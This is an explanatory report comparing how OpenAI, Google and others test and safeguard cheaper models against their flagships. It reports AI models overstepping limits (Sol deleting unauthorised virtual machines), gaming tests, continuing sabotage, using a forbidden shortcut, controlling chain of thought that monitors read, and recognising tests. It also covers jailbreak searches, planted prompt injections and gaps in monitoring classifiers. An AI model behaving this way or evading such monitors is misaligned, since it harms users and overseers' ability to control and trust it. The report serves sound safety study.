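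The flagship-first argument can't justify this release even after the correction, because Pro was the stronger configuration and test results for Thinking couldn't set an upper limit on Pro's abilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI had run the biological tests on the Pro mode as well because the thinking model was already close to the High threshold, according to a passage of the GPT-5 card in the discussion below the post. Mahajan and Wang couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately, but they doubted it had tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking. They also considered it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards. They objected to the precedent and to how little outsiders could learn.

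This problem is harder for outsiders with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models. Almost all had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. In the safety sections, developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without specifying what they had tested or how the model had failed. They also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether a model had learned from a larger model's outputs. Without that information, the user of a distilled model can't tell which flagship's test results might be relevant or whether they still apply.

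This evidence supports better disclosure more directly than deeper testing. Chae and colleagues measured each card's coverage by counting safety-related keywords, which captures only published depth. Their proposed template puts a model's origins first and makes safety benchmarks optional. They designed it for open-weight models, not closed ones such as Haiku or Luna, whose providers can monitor and restrict use.

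Requiring separate tests for every release also means deciding what counts as a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August versions of Sol and Luna, shows that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model in May and June and replaced it in August. If each change counted as a release, OpenAI would have to run three full assessments in about three months. Mahajan and Wang propose a much lighter approach, in which a team of one to three people would prepare a standard set of existing tests and run it on each major release that lacks a substantive system card.

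### Matching depth to exposure

The case for exposure starts from the fact that a model's failure rate doesn't determine how much harm it does. A rough count of harmful answers is:

harmful answers = requests × share of requests that seek something harmful × failure rate on those requests

Suppose one request in a thousand is for something harmful, and both a flagship and a cheap model answer 1% of those requests. A flagship that handles 10 million requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers, and a cheap model that handles a billion would give about 10,000. Even if the cheap model failed a tenth as often, it would still give ten times as many as the flagship. On this reasoning, a developer should prioritize testing its cheap model rather than test it lightly because it is cheap.

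*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a similar calculation to different kinds of request, multiplying the failure rate for each kind by how common that kind is in real use. With a refusal rate of 0.9 for both sexual content and violent extremism, expected exposure differs by an order of magnitude. The paper also warns against treating these counts as a measure of harm, because twice the failure rate on extremism prompts could do far more than twice the damage.

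Exposure depends on more than the number of users. A model that can run code or send email can act on a bad answer. Open access lets in people whom vetting would exclude, and strong safeguards can block some requests that the model itself would allow. The Code's list of risk sources includes tool access, high-volume processing, the number of end users and how easily someone could remove a model's guardrails. It also distinguishes risks that grow with a model's capabilities from risks that grow with its reach. A flagship's test result is most informative about the first kind, and gives little information about how often a model with a hundred times as many users will give someone in crisis bad advice.

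Nobody appears to argue that exposure alone should decide how deeply to test. The most developed proposal is in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. They start from a principle of EU law under which a required evaluation must give useful information about a risk, must have no equally effective but less burdensome alternative, and must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest that if nobody has yet estimated a model's risk, early indicators, including its training and how widely available it will be, could guide the choice of evaluation.

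From there, they would start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results justified it. Their example is a malicious user trying to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three benchmarks they consider, shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up and run. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives more reliable statistics, apparently at the highest cost. A regulator could ask for the cheapest test first and require the others only if warning signs appeared.

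Under this scheme, exposure would affect where testing starts more than where it ends. Cyber testing could stop for a cheap model with a hundred million users if it clearly failed the easiest test, but would have to continue for a less popular model that passed. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that weighing a test's burden against the information it gives still takes judgement, and that researchers haven't yet developed good ways to do it.

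*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) puts more weight on a model's role in people's lives. It focuses on harm that builds up over repeated use, which a test of single answers can miss. It proposes to "scale the evidence to the deployment claim", so that a tool for one isolated task needs less study than a persistent personal adviser. By that standard, a cheap model sold as a daily companion could need a longer study of its effects on users than a flagship sold for coding.

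Developers also consider exposure, though not always when deciding how much to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework as saying that small or private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. In that framework, the scope of a deployment affects how strong the safeguards must be. The paper recommends that the developer state its thresholds, since outsiders probably couldn't check the policy without them.

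Testers can design a test to reflect how people ordinarily use a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. These estimates were generally better than those from traditional evaluations. According to the paper, traditional tests are still crucial for rare and severe failures, which a sample of everyday conversations might not contain.

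Exposure is harder to use as a general rule, because a model can rank high on one part of it and low on another. A cybersecurity model for vetted professionals has few users but powerful abilities and looser restrictions. A single determined user may be enough for a catastrophic misuse, so whether that person can get access matters more than how many others have it. Exposure can also change after testing. An 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made to Luna in July, could greatly increase a model's use without changing the model. Documentation doesn't currently follow use, either. Among the 500 open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the model cards covered.

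### Common ground and dividing questions

All three camps would give a cheap model some tests of its own. Google ran separate content-safety tests and human red-teaming on Gemini 3 Flash, and relied on the Pro results only for the most dangerous capabilities. The Code, which offers the clearest version of the flagship-first argument, still requires light benchmarks on the cheaper model. Mahajan and Wang's standard set of tests and Mougan and colleagues' proposed first stage are also light. In practice, the camps disagree about which results, or which kinds of use, should lead to deeper testing of a cheap model.

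OpenAI's August card combines the three approaches. OpenAI tested behaviour at the lowest effort settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and capability at maximum effort. This division is sensible if most behavioural failures don't get worse with more reasoning, an assumption that customers who choose a higher setting depend on. OpenAI ran separate biological and cyber tests on Sol and Luna, but skipped the AI self-improvement tests because Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July version, which was below the High threshold.

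Whichever of these views is right, developers also have good reason to say where a result borrowed from another model came from. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that developers state which outputs, configurations and groups of users their evidence covers. For a cheap model, this would mean naming the reference model, the version tested and the reasons for expecting the result to hold. Google's Flash card names the reference model and gives a reason in a few sentences, so the disclosure need not take much work.

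The flagship-first view depends on the flagship being at least as capable as the cheaper models in each risk domain. A small model can score lower on average and still be stronger at one dangerous task. Newer small models can also overtake older large ones. Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro across a range of benchmarks, so a developer that treated the older Pro model as the upper limit would have underestimated Flash. If small models rarely exceed the flagship of their own generation in a risk domain, and light benchmarks catch the exceptions, deep capability tests on every small model would add little.

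Safety training may not fully carry over to a smaller model, and those who want separate tests expect the losses to be uneven and hard to predict. If the losses are large but show up in quick automated tests, those who favor focusing on the flagship could accept those tests with little extra work. Failures that appear only in long conversations or under skilled attack would be a stronger reason to test small models deeply.

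Volume matters most for failures that are rare in any one conversation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that a common style of benchmark takes only one or three samples of each prompt. This covers many subjects with little compute but can't estimate how often a model will fail when people send similar requests repeatedly. A heavily used model may therefore need many more samples of the same tests, but not new kinds of test. A developer could also argue that it can fix failures after release because heavy traffic exposes them quickly. That is reasonable for a rude reply or a bad summary, but not for help with a weapon, because the developer can't take the information back.

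The remaining disagreement is over cost. Small models are cheap to run, and testers can limit the cost of repeated sampling in advance by choosing the number of samples, which weakens the argument for skipping automated tests on cheap models. But a biologist or red-teamer costs about the same per day whichever model is being tested. Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden of testing against the developer's size and capacity, since a programme that Google could easily afford might be too much for a small company.

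## What OpenAI tests on its smaller models

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. By September 2026 it was publishing results for its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, on biological weapons, hacking and deception. In between, OpenAI extended most of its automated tests to small models. It ran several slower, more expensive tests only on larger models, and in some cases used the larger model's result to rate the smaller one.

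### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 Pro

In May 2025, a month after releasing GPT-4.1 to software developers, OpenAI added it to ChatGPT and published the model's scores on standard safety tests in a new online Safety Evaluations Hub. The scores covered harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions, but not weapons or hacking.

The system card OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 mostly covered the main fast and thinking models, with results for smaller versions in an appendix. For GPT-5.4 mini, in March 2026, OpenAI published an addendum to an existing card. OpenAI described the High ratings it gave Terra and Luna in mid-2026 as the first for smaller members of a family, so the earlier small models had no High rating and no High-level safeguards to document.

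OpenAI's coverage of the more expensive Pro modes was less consistent. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which led to Mahajan and Wang's complaint. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI said it would generally apply the ordinary model's results to Pro, and would test Pro separately where parallel computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

Two biology tests illustrate this policy. In the first, a model designs DNA to bind strongly to proteins that control genes, and its score is how often its designs beat those of a free design program. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%. In the second, a model must pick which of five plausible candidate proteins really binds to a target. Pro scored 0.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. Both models were well below OpenAI's warning levels of 90% for the first test and 30% for the second, so the parallel mode made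 no difference to the rating. OpenAI had to run Pro to find that out, which supports Mahajan and Wang's request for separate results.

### GPT-5.6: the tests by model

The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 contains OpenAI's most detailed comparison of test coverage within one model family. It covers Sol, Luna and Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. In the table, "no" means OpenAI said it left the model out, and "none reported" means it published no result for that model.

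| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, in text and images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting users' data, confirming risky actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health answers, simulated mental-health conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing dangerous biology and cyber requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology, High level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
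| Cybersecurity, High level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | At least two of five tests |
| Control over the chain of thought | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated use in ChatGPT | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated use as a coding agent | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Readability of the chain of thought | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Biology, Critical level | Yes | None reported | None reported |
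| Cybersecurity, Critical level | Yes | Extended from Sol | Extended from Sol |
| Outside tests of capability and alignment | Yes | None reported | None reported |

The tests given to all three models are mostly automated, and OpenAI can repeat them on another model with little extra labour. On the behaviour tests, Luna usually scored within a few points of Sol.

GPT-5.6 Luna's entry for AI self-improvement relies partly on a September document, because in the July card OpenAI discussed self-improvement test results for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. In September, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Luna on two of these tests, finding bugs in research experiments and writing low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI had therefore tested GPT-5.6 Luna more widely than its written findings in July suggested.

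### How all three models came to be rated High

In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known and severe threat. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge because it considers the lack of such knowledge one of the main obstacles for novices. The virology test has 350 questions, each followed by four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. OpenAI set the warning level at 31%, roughly what the best fifth of 36 human virologists scored, and all three models exceeded it.

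The family also exceeded the warning levels on two of the other three tests. On the fourth, which covers repairing errors in published laboratory procedures, Sol scored highest, at 43.5%, below the warning level of 54%. OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution. It noted that two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and that laboratory studies with human participants could still change the conclusion.

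OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with 63 hacking puzzles that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved. Each model being tested gets a Linux computer with common attack tools and has to recover a hidden string. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but both were above the High threshold. In a second test, the model has to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI left out 6 of the test's 40 challenges because of technical problems.

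OpenAI had already given all three models the same ratings in its card for the limited preview in June. Since the High ratings came before the general release, OpenAI had to show that each model's safeguards were sufficient before selling it widely.

### Ruling out the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI tested Sol for this with an internal test called VulnLMP. Sol received the source code of widely used, hardened software, including web browsers, and could investigate many leads in parallel for days. Independent software then checked whether apparent attacks had worked, because a program can crash without giving an attacker any control.

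Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program, but it did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them.

OpenAI did not report running VulnLMP on Terra or Luna. It extended Sol's result to them because they were smaller and scored lower on simpler tests, such as the hacking puzzles. A weakness in this argument is that short puzzles may not measure the judgement that limited Sol in the long investigations. But the three models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 on it, and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already placed both older models below Critical.

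OpenAI explained less about the Critical level in biology, where the concern is an expert using a model to develop a dangerous new pathogen. It published scores on three design tests only for Sol, and concluded that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical. It presumably relied on the same reasoning as in cybersecurity.

Sol scored far below the warning level on DNA design (13.7% against 90%) and protein binding (7.6% against 30%). It came closer on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble, scoring 0.529 against a warning level of 0.600. The assumption that no smaller model does better matters more as the flagship gets closer to a warning level.

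### Behaviour tests that Luna did not receive

OpenAI simulated Sol's use in ChatGPT and predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy, and that the rate of prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. Forecasts made the same way for GPT-5.5 were typically off by a factor of 1.2 when compared with real traffic.

OpenAI said it tested only Sol this way because it was still expanding its use of the method. This practical reason doesn't imply that the results would matter less for Luna. Luna's content tests use deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI therefore had a forecast of how often Sol would break its rules in everyday use, but published none for Luna, which it designed for the cheapest, highest-volume work.

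A second simulation replayed internal OpenAI coding tasks. Another model simulated the tools and files, so Sol could choose its own actions without affecting real systems. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, but still at a low rate.

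OpenAI also gave examples from real internal use. In one, a user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. Sol later reported that unsaved work might have been lost. Luna's tendency to overstep instructions also matters when it writes code under Sol's direction, but the July card has no figure for that tendency.

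OpenAI left only Luna out of its tests of control over the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Monitoring systems check this reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a model that can control it might be able to hide them. The test pairs more than 13,000 ordinary problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and a low score is reassuring. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol followed the instruction 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra had no more control than earlier models.

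If this kind of control increases with capability, Terra's result gives some reason to expect a low score from Luna too. But shorter reasoning is easier to control, and customers who choose a cheap model will often run it at low reasoning effort. OpenAI gave no reason for omitting Luna. Because the test is automated, OpenAI could have checked Luna on a small sample with little work.

### What the outside testers examined

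OpenAI summarised the work of five outside organisations on the models' capabilities and alignment, and all the findings concern Sol.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of the model and a third version with its refusals removed. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for these tests. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that its judgement had important weaknesses.

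The security company Irregular tested Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and Sol solved 19. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The institute noted that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than those of real companies.

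METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, did not consider its measurement of Sol robust because the model cheated so often. METR judged from other evidence, including incidents OpenAI shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage and found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it had tested.

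OpenAI could apply the capability results to Terra and Luna using the same reasoning it used for the Critical cyber level, but results about tendencies are harder to transfer. The UK institute found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of its cyber test samples and actively continued sabotage already under way in about 1% of cases. Luna's rates could be higher, because a less capable model is not necessarily less inclined to cheat.

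### Safeguards by model

All three GPT-5.6 models share a two-stage monitoring system. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, and it can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Vetted biologists and security professionals can apply for looser limits.

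Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which read the numbers inside the model while it is writing an answer. If they detect a pattern that often comes before harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. These classifiers are also used in the first stage of monitoring, where a flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. At that stage, Luna uses an updated version of the classifiers from GPT-5.5.

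OpenAI said in general terms that it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, but it did not explain why Luna has no activation classifiers. Cost may have played a part, because internal patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and adjust a separate set of classifiers for each one.

On a set of difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gave one figure per subject for the whole model family. Luna's own rate could be lower because it has fewer ways to flag a conversation at the first stage.

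Luna's defences are also more important than its abilities alone would suggest, because it may receive prompts that were blocked on Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also stop some harmless work, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Most of these users will have a legitimate purpose, but the retried prompts are more likely than average to be harmful. Any that go to Luna face one fewer layer of protection than on Sol.

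### How OpenAI tested the safeguards

OpenAI looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. It reasoned that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak at every step would make slow progress. It expected that biological misuse would also require repeated help, which frequent refusals or a ban would disrupt.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for such jailbreaks, and tested the best one it had found on CyberGym, a large set of software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the rate fell to 0% for this jailbreak, though other attacks could still succeed.

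Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them more information than a real attacker would have, including the safety reasoner's reasoning and live classifier results. It fixed everything they reported before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding flaws and developing attacks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. These findings are stronger evidence about the safeguards than the 0% result because they come from outsiders who kept finding new attacks as OpenAI improved the system.

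It is less clear how much of this testing involved Luna. OpenAI said its description of the safeguards applied to all three models unless it named specific ones. By that rule, the outside attacks included Luna, but OpenAI published attack success rates only for Sol. An attack that Sol's activation classifiers would catch might get past Luna's defences, although the attacker would then be using a weaker model.

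After the release, OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 models with GPT-Red, which learns to attack by playing against other models. GPT-Red plants a single message in the conversation or in a tool's output to make a model ignore its instructions. Messages planted in tool output are especially dangerous for small models used as subagents.

### Testing behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting

On 6 August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with new versions of Sol and Luna. Users on the Plus and Pro plans got Sol with a slider for reasoning effort, and users on the Free and Go plans got a new default model. The July versions remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

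OpenAI ran its behaviour tests on the new versions at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use. This also allowed a fair comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model they replaced.

In long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which an automated user tries to draw out a bad reply, 90.1% of Sol's responses complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI described the drop as statistically significant. Luna scored 91.1%. OpenAI released both models after experiments with live traffic showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

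Some behaviour may get worse with more reasoning. In the July card, OpenAI suspected that Sol overstepped its instructions in coding work partly because it became more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. The August versions were for everyday chat rather than coding agents, but OpenAI published no August behaviour scores for the higher settings that Plus subscribers can choose with the slider. Testing both ends of the slider on a smaller set of prompts would show whether results at the low setting are a safe guide to the rest.

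OpenAI also shortened the August capability tests. It skipped the virus-shell test because two of its three Critical-level biology tests had already come back below their warning levels, and it goes by the majority. The result couldn't have changed the decision, but it could have shown whether the new version had moved closer to the threshold on the test where its predecessor had come nearest.

OpenAI did run separate cyber tests on Luna in August, including realistic simulated networks that it had to break into. Luna succeeded in 8 of 13 scenarios, and Sol in 10 of 12. Luna also fell below the High warning level on the web-application test, but OpenAI kept Luna's High rating. OpenAI tested near-final versions of both models, which it judged representative because it added no training aimed at cyber skills before release.

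### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra

On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card for GPT-6 Astra, which had become its flagship earlier that month. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI couldn't infer from Astra's result that the cheaper models were below Critical, and it ran automated cyber tests on both.

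One of these tests uses flaws that became public between June and August 2026, which reduces the chance that a model saw the solutions in training. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of the challenges, GPT-6 Sol on 5.5% and Luna on none. In another test, Astra broke out of 10 of 22 protected software environments, while GPT-6 Sol and Luna each broke out of one. OpenAI rated both cheaper models High but below Critical. It had more direct evidence for Luna's rating than in July, when it had extended Sol's result to Luna.

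In biology OpenAI still relied on a larger model, but this time it gave a reason. It said GPT-6 Luna didn't need separate Critical-level tests because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's flagship, on all four High-level tests. On the virology questions, for example, Luna scored 49.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.5%. OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol for Critical capability and found it below that level. GPT-6 Sol didn't have this exemption, so OpenAI ran the Critical-level tests on it, and it stayed below all four warning levels.

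Both new models exceeded the warning level on only two of the four High-level biology tests, one fewer than in August. OpenAI kept them at High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, so GPT-6 Luna still appears to lack activation classifiers. For Astra, OpenAI had also introduced automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools, which takes significant computing power. The July safeguards did not include this monitoring, so OpenAI probably doesn't apply it when customers use Luna with tools.

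The appendix added more to the published behaviour tests for Luna than any earlier document. OpenAI ran its updated alignment tests on the GPT-6 models and also on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, so some of the first alignment results for GPT-5.6 Luna appeared more than two months after its general release. In one test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in difficult hacking tasks. With maximum reasoning effort and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. None of the GPT-6 models tried to use it. Sol's rate would have been a poor estimate of Luna's, although in this case the cheaper model behaved better.

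A weaker model's low rate of misbehaviour can have more than one explanation. In another test, OpenAI set up a message board where apparent fellow agents encouraged the model to take an unauthorised action. GPT-6 Luna found the board in 76% of runs, and every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI counted misbehaviour only in runs where the model had found the board, which makes the comparison fairer. GPT-6 Sol took the action in 11% of those runs, while Luna never took it or tried to communicate with the other agents.

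Some of the July gaps remained. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's behaviour on 50,319 internal coding tasks and counted 42 serious flags, down from 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reported no such simulation for Luna. It again left Luna out of the tests of control over the chain of thought, saying only that this was in line with earlier cards. GPT-6 Sol showed more control than GPT-5.6 Sol. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it followed the tests' instructions 23.2% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older model. As each generation of Sol gains control, Terra's low score in July becomes a less reliable guide to what a new Luna can do.

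OpenAI revised its cheaper models again within weeks. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a further Luna update dated 29 October and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Publishing a safety document for each revision is a large change from the release of GPT-4.1. A customer who wants to know what OpenAI tested on the current Luna may therefore have to combine the latest update with the September appendix, the Astra card's test descriptions and the July account of the safeguards.

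## What Google, Anthropic and other developers test on their cheaper models

Google has relied more than OpenAI on test results from larger models. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it released five cheaper Gemini models and based most of their severe-risk ratings on tests of a Pro model. In August it assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash separately and found it had reached early-warning levels for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests even its smallest models in most areas but reserves its human experts for stronger ones.

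### How Flash models inherited Pro's ratings

Google uses the term frontier safety for the most severe risks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment. Google set its critical capability levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of these levels. In December 2025, Google applied the Pro model's results in every domain to the less capable Gemini 3 Flash.

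The next six cheaper models followed variations on this approach, with one exception.

| Model | Card published | Main basis for the frontier-safety rating | Google's stated reason | Extra frontier tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Less capable | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Less capable | None |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cybersecurity |
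| 3.5 Flash-Lite | Jul 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase | None |
| 3.6 Flash | Jul 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cybersecurity |
| 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | Its own assessment | None given | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash | Sep 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) uses 3.1 Pro as the reference model, running in Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computation on hard problems. This was a careful choice, because a reference model tested at full strength gives a more reliable upper limit for a small one.

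Google changed its reasoning in May. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company stopped calling Flash less capable than Pro and said instead that Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in frontier safety. The older claim would have been hard to support, because Flash beat 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmark results available for both. Flash led in coding, using tools and operating a computer. Pro still led on academic questions (44.4% to 40.2% on Humanity's Last Exam), abstract puzzles and one test of retrieving details from long texts.

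This pattern made Pro a better reference for some risks than for others, because academic knowledge matters more for weapons, while skill with code and tools matters more for hacking. Google did run additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold. It found the new model below the critical level.

By July the case for using 3.1 Pro had weakened further. The benchmark table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) has ten results for both 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and 3.6 Flash did better on all ten. It scored 49% on long software-engineering tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. Google still described 3.1 Pro as its most generally capable model and relied on it for every domain except cybersecurity.

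The MLE-Bench result is the hardest to reconcile with that decision. On this test of machine-learning engineering, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%, a large gain in a subject close to one of Google's frontier domains. Google may still have been right that the risk had not materially increased, because its critical levels in that domain concern speeding up or automating AI research, which takes much more than completing separate engineering tasks. But Google published its conclusion without the comparison behind it.

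Reliance on Pro was easier to defend for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released the same month, because it was still clearly a small model. Against the 3.1 Pro scores in the 3.6 Flash card, Flash-Lite was behind on seven of nine results, level on a coding test and ahead only on a test of knowledge work. It cost $0.30 per million input tokens. 3.6 Flash, which could outperform the Pro model used to rate it, cost $1.50, three-quarters of the price of 3.1 Pro.

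Outsiders who wanted to check these judgements had to follow references from one document to another. Google's model cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash refer readers to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, whose content-safety section describes its results as consistent with the original assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, which presents the company's full safety reports, named only Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have published a full report on 3.1 Pro elsewhere, but a reader who started from that page would have found evidence about a model two steps removed from 3.6 Flash.

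### What a full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash found

Google gave no reason for assessing 3.7 Flash separately in August. The most likely explanation is that Pro was no longer a plausible upper limit on Flash's capabilities. 3.7 Flash also scored higher than 3.6 Flash on a set of realistic biology research tasks, with 82.1% against 76.1%.

The assessment followed the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. For CBRN weapons, experts sought the model's help with two scenarios, and Google found that it gave them a modest advantage over what people could find on the web. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold because some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. It judged the model to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get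 certain details.

The CBRN alert may have been the first in the Gemini 3 series, since Google's 3.5 and 3.6 Flash cards mention an earlier alert only for cybersecurity. If it was, the full assessment revealed a warning sign that results borrowed from Pro had not shown, and 3.6 Flash, released a month earlier, could have been close to the same threshold. Google also needed skilled people to find the warning sign, because a multiple-choice test can measure what a model knows about pathogens but not how much guidance it needs to produce a usable plan.

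In cybersecurity, 3.7 Flash again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. In studies with human participants, it had some success changing people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversation, but not enough to trigger an alert. It could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't link them into a research project without human help.

Google also tested stealth, meaning how well a model can act undetected, and situational awareness, meaning how well it understands its own circumstances. 3.7 Flash was similar to 3.1 Pro on stealth and stronger on situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test environment but couldn't get around the restrictions there. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users, so a developer that assumed Flash was only as aware as Pro would have trusted Flash's behaviour scores too much.

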